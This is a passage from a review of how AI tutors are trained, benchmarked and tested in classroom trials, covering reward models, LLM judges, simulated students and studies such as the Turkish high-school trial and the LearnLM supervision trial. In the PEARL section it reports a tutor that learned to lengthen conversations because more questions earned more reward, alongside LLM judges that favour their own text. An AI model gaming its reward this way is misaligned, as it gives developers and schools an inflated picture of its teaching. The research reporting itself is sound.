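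probability that reply A is better than reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and a reply that scores one point higher than the other has a probability of about 0.73. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences. The best version matched people's preferences on 74% of 414 test pairs, compared with 64% and 68% for two much larger general-purpose reward models. A tutor trained on the best version would still get the wrong signal about one time in four.

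Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, trained a tutor from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model first learned to imitate tutors in existing dialogues, then learned from pairs of replies to the same wrong solution. Each pair contained a good reply by GPT-5 and a copy that GPT-4.1 had made worse, for instance by revealing the answer. The best version also received the correct solution and a note saying whether the student was right. GPT-5 judged 13.7% of the original model's replies to be free of factual errors, compared with 60.1% of the trained model's. The tutor often copied a wrong number, so the researchers added 20,000 pairs in which only the numbers differed, and that share rose to 70.1%. GPT-5's own replies scored 96.2%.

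Human raters nevertheless preferred the small tutor to GPT-5 in 54.3% of comparisons. With only 35 dialogues, that is no better than a tie, but even this is surprising because the small tutor makes so many more mistakes. Raters most often complained that GPT-5 revealed the final answer and gave students less support for their own reasoning.

Training on whole conversations brings in the problem of length. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, let a tutor practise on a simulated student and rewarded it on eight qualities, including accuracy, withholding the answer and emotional support. The scores rose, but the average conversation grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. The tutor had found that more questions earned more reward, and a simulated student doesn't close the laptop. So the researchers added a penalty:

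new reward = b + (r − b) × γ^(extra turns)

Here r is the original reward, which is rounded to one of five levels, and b is the bottom of that level's band. Extra turns are those beyond the shortest completed conversation on the same problem, and γ is a number no greater than 1. If a conversation earns 0.9 in a band that starts at 0.8, and γ is 0.9, ten extra turns reduce the reward to about 0.83. A long conversation therefore loses credit but never falls below one in a lower band. With the penalty, the average conversation length fell from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. The score for guidance fell from 93.3 to 88.6, while the average over all eight qualities rose slightly.

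Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the judge, gave the trained tutor 76.5 out of 100 for withholding the answer, up from 41.1 before training. GPT-5.1 scored only 51.6, although it had instructions to teach by asking questions. But when experienced teachers compared whole conversations without knowing which tutor was which, they chose GPT-5.1 in 52% of cases and the trained tutor in 38%. GPT-5.1 was more accurate and adapted better to the student, and the teachers may well have cared more about that than about withholding the answer. This fits the order of priorities that Petukhova and Kochmar's judges settled on.

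Rewarding a tutor for being less direct may not be the best way to make it less direct. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) reports that a tutor gave better guidance and leaked the answer less often when the researchers left directness out of the reward. The tutor leaked the answer in 4 replies instead of 7, but the test had only 30 questions, so this is at most a hint. None of these training studies tested whether real students learned more.

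### Writing and language lessons

The eight criteria are written for problems with one mistake and one answer, but a ten-year-old's story may have forty things wrong with it and no correct version for the tutor to withhold. With a story, the tutor comes closest to giving the answer when it rewrites the child's sentences.

Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Conditions for LLM-Generated Feedback in Primary Writing*, worked with four English specialists to develop six criteria for feedback on stories and persuasive essays by Australian Year 5 pupils. The feedback should be clear, specific, helpful, relevant to what the pupil wrote, manageable for the pupil, and effective overall. MRBench has no counterpart to "manageable". Manageability matters here because a comment can be correct and clear but still ask for more than a child of that age can do.

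The specialists then rated feedback on 56 pieces of writing without knowing whether a tutor or GPT-4 Turbo had written it. The tutors' largest lead was on helpfulness, at 0.43 points on a five-point scale. The specialists often rated the LLM's comments as equally clear and manageable, but found them generic and too concerned with the surface of the writing. One comment on a long, loosely organised story dealt only with technical skills. The model dates from April 2024, and only one specialist scored most of the pieces, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current products. It is still worth checking feedback for these faults, because a fluent comment about commas looks like good feedback to someone who hasn't read the story.

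*Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) proposes six criteria for L2-Bench, a benchmark for AI systems in language teaching. Feedback should diagnose the error accurately, consider whether the learner's wording suits the occasion, suggest why the error occurred, pick out what matters most, help the learner do better next time, and build the habit of self-checking. A tutor that looks only for grammatical errors would miss that a job application is far too casual. Picking out what matters most is a criterion because a learner shown every error at once may become anxious and can't tell which ones to work on.

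Learners' errors often come from their first language. A teacher who knows that language can predict where its word order or lack of articles will cause trouble, and could give an assistant an instruction such as "Check for missing articles, and explain the rule once."

Knight and colleagues also give an example of guidance that withholds the correction. The assistant tells the learner that her paragraph contains three subject-verb agreement errors and asks her to find them. This works if she knows the rule and slipped, but it would not work for an irregular past tense she has never met. Nobody can deduce "went" from "go", so the assistant should give her the answer.

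## Who can judge a tutoring reply

Scores for guidance, tone or a clear next step depend on judgement. Researchers can ask teachers to score the replies, or they can use a language model, known as an LLM judge. They can also have the tutor talk to a simulated student, a program that plays the pupil, and see whether that student improves.

| Source of judgement | What it can see | Cost | How it tends to err |
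|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | The conversation, and from experience how children of that age react | Hours of skilled work | They disagree, and they have to guess what the pupil will do next |
| LLM judge | The conversation and any reference answer it receives | Very little per reply | It overrates half-good replies, misses false statements and may favour text like its own |
| Simulated student | How the conversation might continue | Little, even for thousands of conversations | It makes unrealistic mistakes and may recover too easily |

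None of the three can see whether a real pupil learned anything.

### Scoring a judge against people

Researchers usually check an automatic judge by comparing its labels with human ones. In 2025 more than 50 teams competed to reproduce human labels at BEA, a workshop on language technology in education (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*). Teams received 2,476 labelled replies to students' mistakes in mathematics, then had their programs label 1,547 new ones. In four tracks, the programs labelled replies "yes", "to some extent" or "no" on criteria from MRBench. In a fifth, they had to identify which tutor had written each reply.

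About 74% of the test replies clearly identified the student's mistake, 9% did so to some extent and 17% did not. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore be right 74% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the organisers ranked programs by macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels. That program scores 0.85 on "yes" and 0 on the other two labels, so its macro F1 is (0.85 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 0.28.

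Here is an invented judge that does better on 100 replies in the same proportions.

| Human label | Judge says "yes" | "To some extent" | "No" | F1 for this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (74) | 70 | 4 | 0 | 0.93 |
| To some extent (9) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.35 |
| No (17) | 2 | 1 | 14 | 0.88 |

This judge is right 87% of the time and has a macro F1 of 0.72, but it correctly labels only three of the nine half-good replies. The best program in the competition scored almost the same. The next table gives the best macro F1 in each track, multiplied by 100, beside the score for always choosing the most common label.

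| Track | Best program | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 71.81 | 28.27 |
| Locates the mistake | 59.83 | 24.50 |
| Gives guidance | 58.34 | 23.13 |
| Makes the next step clear | 70.85 | 21.98 |
| Which tutor wrote the reply | 96.98 | 2.44 |

When the organisers merged "yes" with "to some extent", the best score for identifying the mistake rose to 91.85. Programs could separate useless replies from the rest, but they had trouble with middling replies.

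The programs were much better at recognising a tutor than at judging its teaching, partly because some of them used the fact that each tutor had replied only once per conversation. The result still shows that tutors have recognisable styles, so a judge trained on human labels might learn to reward a style.

The human labels are somewhat uncertain. Kappa was 0.65 among the four people who labelled most of the development data and 0.64 among the six organisers, just above the 0.60 that McHugh treats as the minimum. A program that disagreed with the labels may have been right in the conversation that the most programs got wrong. In that conversation, a family of seven shares 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies, and each person gets "the same number of each dessert". The student correctly worked out 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies each, but rejected the answer because the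 three numbers differed. GPT-4 replied that the answer was right and that the question did not require three equal numbers. The raters gave this reply a "no" on all four criteria, although it clears up the misreading. They gave a "yes" for locating the mistake to a human expert who had written "The answer should be 18".

### How well LLM judges do

Maurya and colleagues tried two LLM judges on MRBench and found both unreliable. One was Prometheus2, a model built to evaluate text. They measured the correlation between its scores and the human labels, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Most of the correlations were negative. For identifying the mistake, the correlation was −0.67 for Phi3's replies and −0.07 for GPT-4's. For guidance, it was −0.51 for Phi3's and −0.21 for GPT-4's. Only the correlations for sounding human were positive for every tutor, and none exceeded 0.18.

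Random ratings should give a correlation close to zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for −0.67. Prometheus2 may have applied the scale backwards, because the prompt used 1 for "yes" and 3 for "no", while the model was trained on scales where higher numbers are better. Reversing its scores would not help much with the stronger tutors, whose correlations are close to zero. Maurya and colleagues call the experiment preliminary because they used one prompt and two fairly small judges.

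Judges tested in 2026 agree better with people, especially when they have a narrow question and something to check the reply against. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), the judge received an expert's answer and scored how many of its teaching points each reply covered. On 100 replies, its agreement with one expert reached a kappa of 0.66, using a version of kappa that counts a near miss as partial agreement.

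Broader questions are harder to answer. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared how an LLM judge and eight people who had tutored mathematics ranked replies. The two rankings correlated at 0.79 for how caring a reply was but only 0.54 for how useful it was, which presumably matters more to a school.

The small judge in *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, which scored four commercial tutors in 2026, was too generous. Its macro F1 scores ranged from 55 to 69 on the four BEA criteria. Of the replies that people had labelled as identifying the mistake "to some extent", it labelled 65% "yes". That share was 50% before its developers added 12,150 replies written and labelled by Claude Opus 4.7 to its training data. The extra training made it better at clear cases but worse at doubtful ones. A judge like this can make a tutor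 that gives vague corrections look nearly as good as one that gives precise ones.

LLM judges are also weak at detecting false statements. In Qian and colleagues' study, the judge o3-pro matched the reference labels 74% of the time across sixteen qualities of feedback, close to the human coders' average of 78%. On hallucinations alone, o3-pro matched 84% of the time and the human coders 96%. The human figures come from a very small sample, but the coders had consulted hallucination labels from o3 and o3-pro while coding, which should have narrowed the gap. An LLM judge is therefore a poor replacement for a subject expert in checking whether a tutor's statements are true.

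*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a dental health coach, summarises other known biases. The order in which judges see two replies affects their verdict, and judges tend to favour their own writing. The second bias matters for studies such as Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar's, in which GPT-5 checked both its own replies and a rival tutor's for factual errors. Using a panel of small judges from different companies may help. In one study, such a panel followed human ratings better than a single large judge did.

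### How realistic simulated students are

A judge who reads a single reply can't see what the pupil does with it. With a simulated student, researchers can at least continue the conversation, as often as they like, without exposing children to bad tutoring.

TutorMoments, a test from the research institute Ai2 (2026), combines a simulated student with teachers' judgement. Experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of real tutoring and marked the moments when the tutor had to choose between making the problem easier and leaving more of the reasoning to the student. *TutorMoments Preview* includes 462 of the transcripts. In the test, one LLM takes over as the tutor at a marked moment, and another plays the student. The test begins with a real student's words, but everything after that depends on how well the second LLM imitates the student.

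Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of imitation in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, using chats between middle-school pupils and human tutors on the platform Eedi. At each of the pupil's turns, an LLM wrote what the pupil might say next, and the researchers compared it with what the pupil actually said. The table shows how often the LLM and the pupil made the same kind of move, such as giving an answer, and how often the LLM made the same error when the pupil made one.

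| Simulated student | Same kind of move | Same error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with simple instructions | 50.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with the pupil's personality profile | 52.7% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, told how the researchers would score it | 57.6% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real chats | 66.7% | 6.6% |
| The same model, trained further to score well | 68.4% | 5.3% |

Most researchers who use simulated students instruct a general-purpose model to behave like a pupil, which the first three rows show is the weaker method. Training on real chats made the simulated pupils more lifelike, but they still rarely made the right mistake. No teacher could predict every wrong answer either, and the study has no human score for comparison. LLMs did most of the labelling, although experienced tutors checked a sample. Even so, the simulation is worst at reproducing mistakes, which are the main thing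 a tutor has to deal with in these tests.

LLMs that simulate pupils can also fall back on their own competence when they are supposed to hold a misconception, as *AdaTutor* (2026) notes. If the program playing our first pupil stops adding the denominators after any friendly remark, every tutor will seem to have corrected her mistake.

In *TutorGym*, LLMs that learned from the lessons of older tutoring systems improved at a rate very similar to that of human students. A realistic average learning rate is useful for planning practice, but it can hide individual mistakes that no child would make.

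Simulated students are also a poor substitute for asking pupils what they think. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) tested whether LLMs could predict learners' ratings of feedback on high-school biology. The LLMs had only limited success, both for groups and for individuals, even when given the learners' past ratings.

### How the definition of success changes the result

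Even with the same conversations, the success rate depends on what counts as success. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *MisconceptDialogue*, had five small open models tutor a simulated student, played by GPT-5-mini, who held a particular misconception in mathematics. After five turns of tutoring, the student tried a new problem that tested the same idea. This produced 2,250 conversations, which the researchers scored in three ways:

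- Exact match looks for the correct answer in the expected form.
- Number match accepts the right number in another form, with a small tolerance.
- An LLM judge also gives credit for paraphrases and sound reasoning.

Suppose a pupil has to add 2/5 and 1/3, and the expected answer is 11/15. If she writes 22/30, exact match marks this wrong, although the value is right. If she writes "I'd make them both fifteenths, so that's 6 and 5", she has understood the method but hasn't finished the sum. Number match would probably mark this wrong, but an LLM judge might well accept it.

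The table gives each tutor's success rate in per cent. Three different LLMs acted as judges.

| Tutor | Exact match | Number match | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44.4 | 46.4 | 81.8 | 76.2 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.3 | 46.4 | 84.4 | 77.8 | 80.4 |
| Phi-4 | 42.4 | 47.1 | 83.6 | 78.2 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.2 | 44.4 | 79.1 | 74.4 | 76.9 |
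| Mistral-7B | 40.2 | 44.4 | 77.8 | 70.2 | 73.6 |
| Average | 42.1 | 45.8 | 81.3 | 75.4 | 78.2 |

Qwen-2.5-7B ranks first by exact match, Phi-4 by number match and Qwen3.5-9B according to GPT-5-mini. But Qwen-2.5-7B's lead by exact match is five conversations out of 450, so the order at the top means very little. The same conversations yield a success rate of 42% or 81% depending on the scoring method, while the choice of tutor changes the rate by only a few points.

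Lee and colleagues examined the 949 conversations that failed exact match but passed the GPT-5-mini judge. In 222 of them, the student had the right number in an unexpected form. In the other 727, the judge had accepted a paraphrase or credited the reasoning. Three annotators also read 100 coherent conversations and by majority vote counted 88% as successes, close to the LLM judges' 85% to 89% and far above the 52% from exact match. On 100 less coherent conversations, the judges were slightly stricter than the annotators. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, with an average kappa of 0.51 on the coherent set, so their majority vote is a rather uncertain standard.

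The annotators could confirm that the student's words showed understanding, but not that the tutor had produced it, because GPT-5-mini can already do the mathematics. To test how much the tutoring mattered, Lee and colleagues gave some tutors a deliberately wrong diagnosis of the student's misconception. These tutors succeeded 80.8% of the time, compared with 76.6% for tutors with the correct diagnosis and 78.5% for tutors with none, but these differences could be due to chance.

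The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated student may have recovered regardless of what the tutor said. The student solved only 6.6% of the test problems without tutoring, so it needed some help, but perhaps almost any help would have been enough. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. One advantage of simulation is that researchers can use a wrong diagnosis on purpose, which would be irresponsible with struggling children.

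### Tutoring over weeks

Most of these tests last for a few turns, but a pupil may use a tutor all term. Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models* describes EduClaw-Bench, which follows AI tutors for 30 days with simulated learners based on real records of students' answers. Almost none of the combinations of model and supporting software, including some with GPT-5.5, kept up strong tutoring for the whole period. Over a month, a tutor has to keep track of what the learner has mastered, space out practice and stick to a plan. Simulated learners can test whether it does these things, but they are less suited to testing whether a child would keep using the tutor for that long.

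LongTutor starts with a long history of a learner's work instead of building one day by day. *RegulaTutor* (2026) used LongTutor's 1,000 human-annotated cases, each with 199 records of past work. The tutor must find the relevant evidence, diagnose the difficulty and then teach. Scoring the three stages separately is sensible, because a tutor can have a pupil's whole history and still not use it when teaching.

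### From a high score to a good tutor

A vendor whose tutor does well on a benchmark will want schools to conclude that it teaches well. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The test cases resemble what real students bring.
2. The criteria capture good teaching.
3. The judge applies the criteria correctly.

There is a strong case against the first premise. MRBench covers only mistakes and confusion, and most of its students were LLMs. Lee and colleagues asked five models whether a student's work was right, first with only the latest message and then with the whole conversation. On the BEA data, where every student was wrong, the extra context raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 55% to 86%. On another dataset, where three quarters of the answers were right, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 51% to 32%. All five models were more likely to call the work wrong as the conversation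 got longer. This bias raises a model's score on a test without correct answers, but in a class of capable students it would lead the model to call correct work wrong.

The second premise is mostly untested. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of LLM tutors. Of these, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching and only 34 measured any outcome for the learner or the task. A tutor can do well on one and not the other. Adak and colleagues cite a tutor that students found more engaging than reading but that gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning. Maurya and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels for single replies do not measure what students learn.

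A criterion can also measure something narrower than its name suggests. Of the five models Lee and colleagues tested, Mistral-7B was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones in the mixed collection but the worst at naming the misconception behind an error. It picked the correct misconception from a list of 55 at most 25.5% of the time. A benchmark that gives credit for "identifying the mistake" could rank it first, even though it would often fail to identify the misconception that needs explaining.

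The third premise is easier to defend, at least for comparing tutors. If a judge's errors are random, they tend to cancel out over hundreds of replies, so a judge that is unreliable about one reply can still rank tutors fairly well. All three judges in the table above put Mistral-7B last. But errors that favour one kind of reply, such as leniency towards vague corrections, don't cancel out. Anyone who uses an LLM judge should have teachers label a sample that includes plenty of half-good replies, then compare the judge's results with theirs for each label.

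People who build tutors reasonably reply that a classroom trial can take a year, and by then the model in the trial is out of date. On this view, a rough test today is more useful to a school than a careful evaluation of last year's product. Edtech Insiders quotes the investor Jennifer Carolan as saying that AI tutors are improving faster than she had imagined. One team in her Stanford class reached the leaderboard of a tutoring benchmark within a few weeks.

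Benchmarks are better at ruling out bad tutors than at identifying good ones. A tutor that praises a wrong answer in a benchmark will very probably do the same in a classroom, so a school can reject it without a year-long trial. But a team that climbs a leaderboard in weeks may have built a good tutor or may have learned what the test rewards, and a school can't tell which from the score alone.

Slow studies can also test a scoring criterion rather than a single product. A trial could test whether pupils whose tutors score higher for guidance later do better on their own. If they do, developers could score each new model for guidance as soon as it comes out, and the trial's result would remain useful long after the models in it had been retired.

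## Learning that remains without the assistant

Suppose an assistant helps our first pupil with 1/3 + 1/4. A researcher who wants to know whether the help worked can look at four outcomes:

- Satisfaction is how much she liked the help and how much she thinks she learned.
- Performance with the assistant is how many sums she gets right while she can use it.
- Unaided performance soon after is how many she gets right alone at the end of the lesson.
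- Unaided performance later or on new problems is whether she can add 2/5 and 1/3 next week, or use common denominators in a question of a kind she hasn't met.

A platform can collect the first two during ordinary use. The other two need a test without the assistant. They also need a comparison group, because pupils who have only lessons and textbooks improve too. Trials that measured several of these outcomes have found that one can improve while another gets worse.

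### A plain chatbot and a guarded tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known of these trials, which involved nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem used the same idea as one of the practice problems.

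The researchers assigned about fifty classes to three conditions, which differed only in the practice part. The control group had their books and notes. A second group also had a plain GPT-4 chatbot instructed to help with the problem. A third group had a guarded tutor, the same chatbot instructed to give hints but never the full solution. Its instructions also contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Graders from outside the school marked the work.

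The table shows the control group's average scores and what they become after adding the estimated effect of each tool.

| Condition | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

In the exam result for the plain chatbot, the score fell by 5.4 points out of 100, with a margin of error from about 1 point to about 10. People often quote this as a 17% fall, which is relative to the baseline score of 32.1.

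The guarded tutor's students did more than twice as well as the control group in practice but no better in the exam. The margin of error for their exam result runs from about 3 points worse to 2 points better, so any gain was probably small, not the large one you would expect from the practice scores alone.

The plain chatbot could have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods or by letting them copy its answers without thinking. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tests both explanations. The researchers asked the chatbot each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. If its wrong methods had misled students, they should have done worse on the matching exam problems, but the researchers found no evidence of this. The chatbot's arithmetic slips lowered students' practice scores about as much as its errors of method,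 although students should find slips easier to catch. The most common message from students was "What is the answer?" Together, these findings suggest that students were copying the chatbot's answers.

Unlike the plain chatbot, the guarded tutor had access to the right answer and withheld the solution. The trial can't separate the effects of these two safeguards. If copying was the main problem, withholding the solution probably mattered more.

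Students misjudged their own learning. Those who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who used the guarded tutor thought they had done better. A school that relied on a student survey would have been satisfied with both products.

### How to read an effect size

Different trials use different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common scale:

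effect size = (average score of one group − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores

In the Turkish exam, the control group's scores had a standard deviation of 27.7 points, so the plain chatbot's effect of −5.4 points is an effect size of −0.19 (−5.4 / 27.7). If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile.

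*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an average effect of 0.19 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29) across 14 experiments that gave learners AI during a task and then tested them without it. For comparison, it gives a median effect of 0.10 across 747 randomised trials in education that used standardised tests, and an average of 0.29 for structured tutoring by people. The 0.19 average covers both plain chatbots and guarded tutors, so it is a poor forecast for any one product.

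An effect size also depends on the test. A few questions on a topic students have just practised usually show a larger effect than a national examination covering a whole year. An effect of 0.30 on a short test of one topic is therefore not three times as good as 0.10 on a standardised test.

### LearnLM with a human supervisor

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi, compared AI with human tutors, whereas the Turkish trial compared it with books. It ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 and involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The model was LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google had trained further for teaching.

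The students worked through short units of multiple-choice questions in which every wrong option corresponded to a known misconception. A student who got the first question of a unit wrong received help and then tried the same question again.

The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to written hints and 74 to tutoring by text chat. Each time one of the 74 needed help, the platform randomly assigned the session to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM with a human supervisor, so the same student could have both kinds of session. The screen looked the same in each. In the LearnLM sessions, the model drafted every message, and one of 17 experienced tutors approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it.

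The trial measured three outcomes. The first was whether the student got the same question right on the second attempt, and the second was whether she got any question right in the rest of the unit. The third, which the researchers call knowledge transfer, was whether she got the first question of the next unit right on the same day, before any further help. The last column gives the difference in percentage points, with its 95% interval.

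| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervisor | LearnLM minus human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | +1.8 (−1.7 to +5.4) |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | +0.4 (−2.5 to +3.3) |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | +5.5 (−1.4 to +12.4) |

Supervised LearnLM and the human tutors did about equally well on the first two outcomes, and both did much better than the hints. These outcomes are weak evidence of lasting learning, because a student who has just discussed a question with a tutor has a good chance of answering it. The third outcome is the best evidence in the trial, because the student answers a new question alone.

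The 5.5-point advantage on that third outcome has attracted the most attention, but its interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with LearnLM being slightly worse than a human tutor or much better. The researchers put the probability that it is better at 93.6%. The evidence that LearnLM is better than hints is stronger, with an advantage of 10.1 points and an interval from 4.6 to 15.4. That comparison isn't purely random, though, because when a student cancelled a tutoring session, the researchers counted the session as a hint.

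The uncertainty is probably larger than the interval indicates, because the 971 tutoring sessions came from only 74 students. The analysis adjusts for how well each student did before the trial but, as the paper describes it, otherwise treats their sessions as separate observations. The third outcome leaves out students who did not start the next unit that day, so it covers 75% of the sessions with a human tutor and 70% of those with LearnLM. If the extra students who stopped after working with LearnLM were weaker, the result would be too favourable to LearnLM.

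The comparison may also understate LearnLM's effect, because some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from its drafts. If they used these in their own sessions, the difference between those sessions and LearnLM's would have narrowed.

### Five errors in 3,617 drafts

In the same trial, LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged. The researchers later reported no harmful content and five factual errors (about 0.1% of the drafts), a safety record that is often quoted.

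That figure is a minimum, because the tutors looked for errors only in the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten during the trial. Five errors in 926 drafts is 0.5%, but that isn't a fair estimate for all the drafts, since tutors were more likely to edit the bad ones. Nobody counted false statements that a hurried tutor approved, and the Munich count of GPT-4's errors has a similar gap.

In two of the five errors, LearnLM misquoted the option the student had chosen. It told one student, "you're saying 'D) Certain'", when the option was "Impossible". A student could spot that mistake, but it might well make her doubt that the tutor had processed her answer correctly.

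LearnLM's task was also easier than that of many assistants. The platform supplied the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, so LearnLM seldom had to diagnose the mistake. Its error rate is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant would perform when given a photograph of a page of working.

Besides catching errors, the supervisors often changed how LearnLM taught. They made 44.3% of their edits to change the pace, typically by letting a student move on when LearnLM wanted to keep asking why an answer was right. Another 33.6% made a message clearer or better suited to the situation, and 19.5% changed the tone. One tutor said that students sometimes got so frustrated that they lost all interest in the question. Nobody knows how these students would have done if every draft had gone straight to them, so the trial supports using LearnLM only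 with a trained teacher supervising it.

Google makes the model and Eedi runs the platform, so the researchers had an interest in a good result. They published their uncertainty intervals and the limits of their design, which makes the work easier to check, but an independent team should repeat it. The newsletter No More Marking adds that an AI tutor has to be better than textbooks and older tutoring systems as well as human tutors. Eedi's written hints are one such older product. LearnLM did better than the hints but, unlike them, needed a teacher's time.

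### Asking AI to explain or to write

Contractor and Reyes tested an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about one of three topics (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI and had ChatGPT open. The others had the web and the library. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, both unannounced and without help.

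The first column of results in the table compares all students who were allowed to use AI with the control group. The other columns group the students who used AI by what they used it for. All figures are effect sizes.

| Outcome | Free to use AI | Had AI explain | Did both | Had AI write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, same day, AI allowed | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.89 | +1.50 |
| Test, same day, no AI | +0.28 | +0.34 | +0.58 | +0.29 |
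| Test, a week later, no AI | +0.21 | +0.24 | +0.28 | −0.24 |
| Essay, a week later, no AI | +0.24 | +0.23 | +0.25 | −0.14 |

Access to AI seems to have helped these students learn, and part of the gain was still there a week later. The later results are less certain, because each falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Students with access to AI broke the rules more often on the same-day test, though nobody did a week later. Leaving out the students who admitted breaking the rules cuts the same-day effect from 0.28 to 0.15.

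The students who had AI write for them, rather than explain, handed in by far the best essays but had no advantage left a week later. But Contractor and Reyes randomised only access to AI. A research assistant then read the chat logs and sorted the students by how they had used it. Of the roughly 70 students who had used the ChatGPT account, only 9%, about six people, had simply had it do the work. Students who hand over an essay may also care less about the topic, and would perhaps have learned less without AI too.

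Better evidence comes from experiments that randomise how people use the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four, steering learners towards doing their own thinking raised their later test scores, with effects from 0.13 to 0.78. One of these is the Turkish trial, where students with the guarded tutor scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in the exam than students with the plain chatbot. In the fifth experiment, students learned no more from a tutor with built-in support than from ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results. Steering therefore often helps, but telling students to use AI well may not be enough.

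A plain chatbot harmed learning in Turkey and helped it at Middlebury, and several differences between the trials might explain why. The Turkish students were working on practice problems, and a student can copy the answer to one in seconds. The Middlebury students had to learn about gene editing for a test, which gave them a reason to ask for explanations, and more than half of those with access to ChatGPT asked it to explain a concept. The Turkish students were also younger, and their chatbot was wrong half of the time. Neither trial shows which of these differences mattered.

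The Middlebury students also had little else to do with their 35 minutes, and those with AI spent as long on the task as those without. At home, students who finish early can stop studying. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined activity logs from ALEKS, a commercial mathematics platform, and links generative AI to shorter study time and less knowledge. Logs can't rule out other causes as a randomised trial can, and four of the paper's authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. But a study of Chinese secondary students that Contractor and Reyes cite is also consistent with AI reducing learning by shortening study time. The loss in exam scores was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest, while those who took as long as other students scored just as well.

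As in Turkey, students' impressions were unreliable. Middlebury students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their later test scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the measured effect was 3.9 points. Students who had been free to use it guessed 3.0, so some experience with the tool seems to have made them more realistic.

### Compared with lessons, revision and homework

A trial's result depends on what the comparison group was doing. Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor designed around research on teaching with a Harvard physics class that used active learning, in which students work on problems instead of only listening. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports that students learned more from the tutor, a more impressive result than if the comparison had been with a textbook. However, the students decided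 how long to spend with the tutor, so the result combines the effect of the teaching with the effect of how they used their time. The result also comes from a tutor that researchers built carefully for one course, at a university whose students are unusually well prepared.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary revision with Medly, an AI platform that sets exam-style science questions and marks the written answers. Year 9 and 10 students in English secondary schools spent four weeks revising a biology, chemistry or physics topic they had already studied. Half were assigned a 30-minute Medly activity each week. The rest had 30 minutes a week to revise with anything else they liked, and some classes used other digital platforms.

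Students in the Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 on the final test, and the other students averaged 11.39. The effect size (Hedges' g, which includes a small correction for sample size) was 0.33, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.48. Harrison and colleagues found a positive effect in all three subjects and no clear sign that it differed for disadvantaged students.

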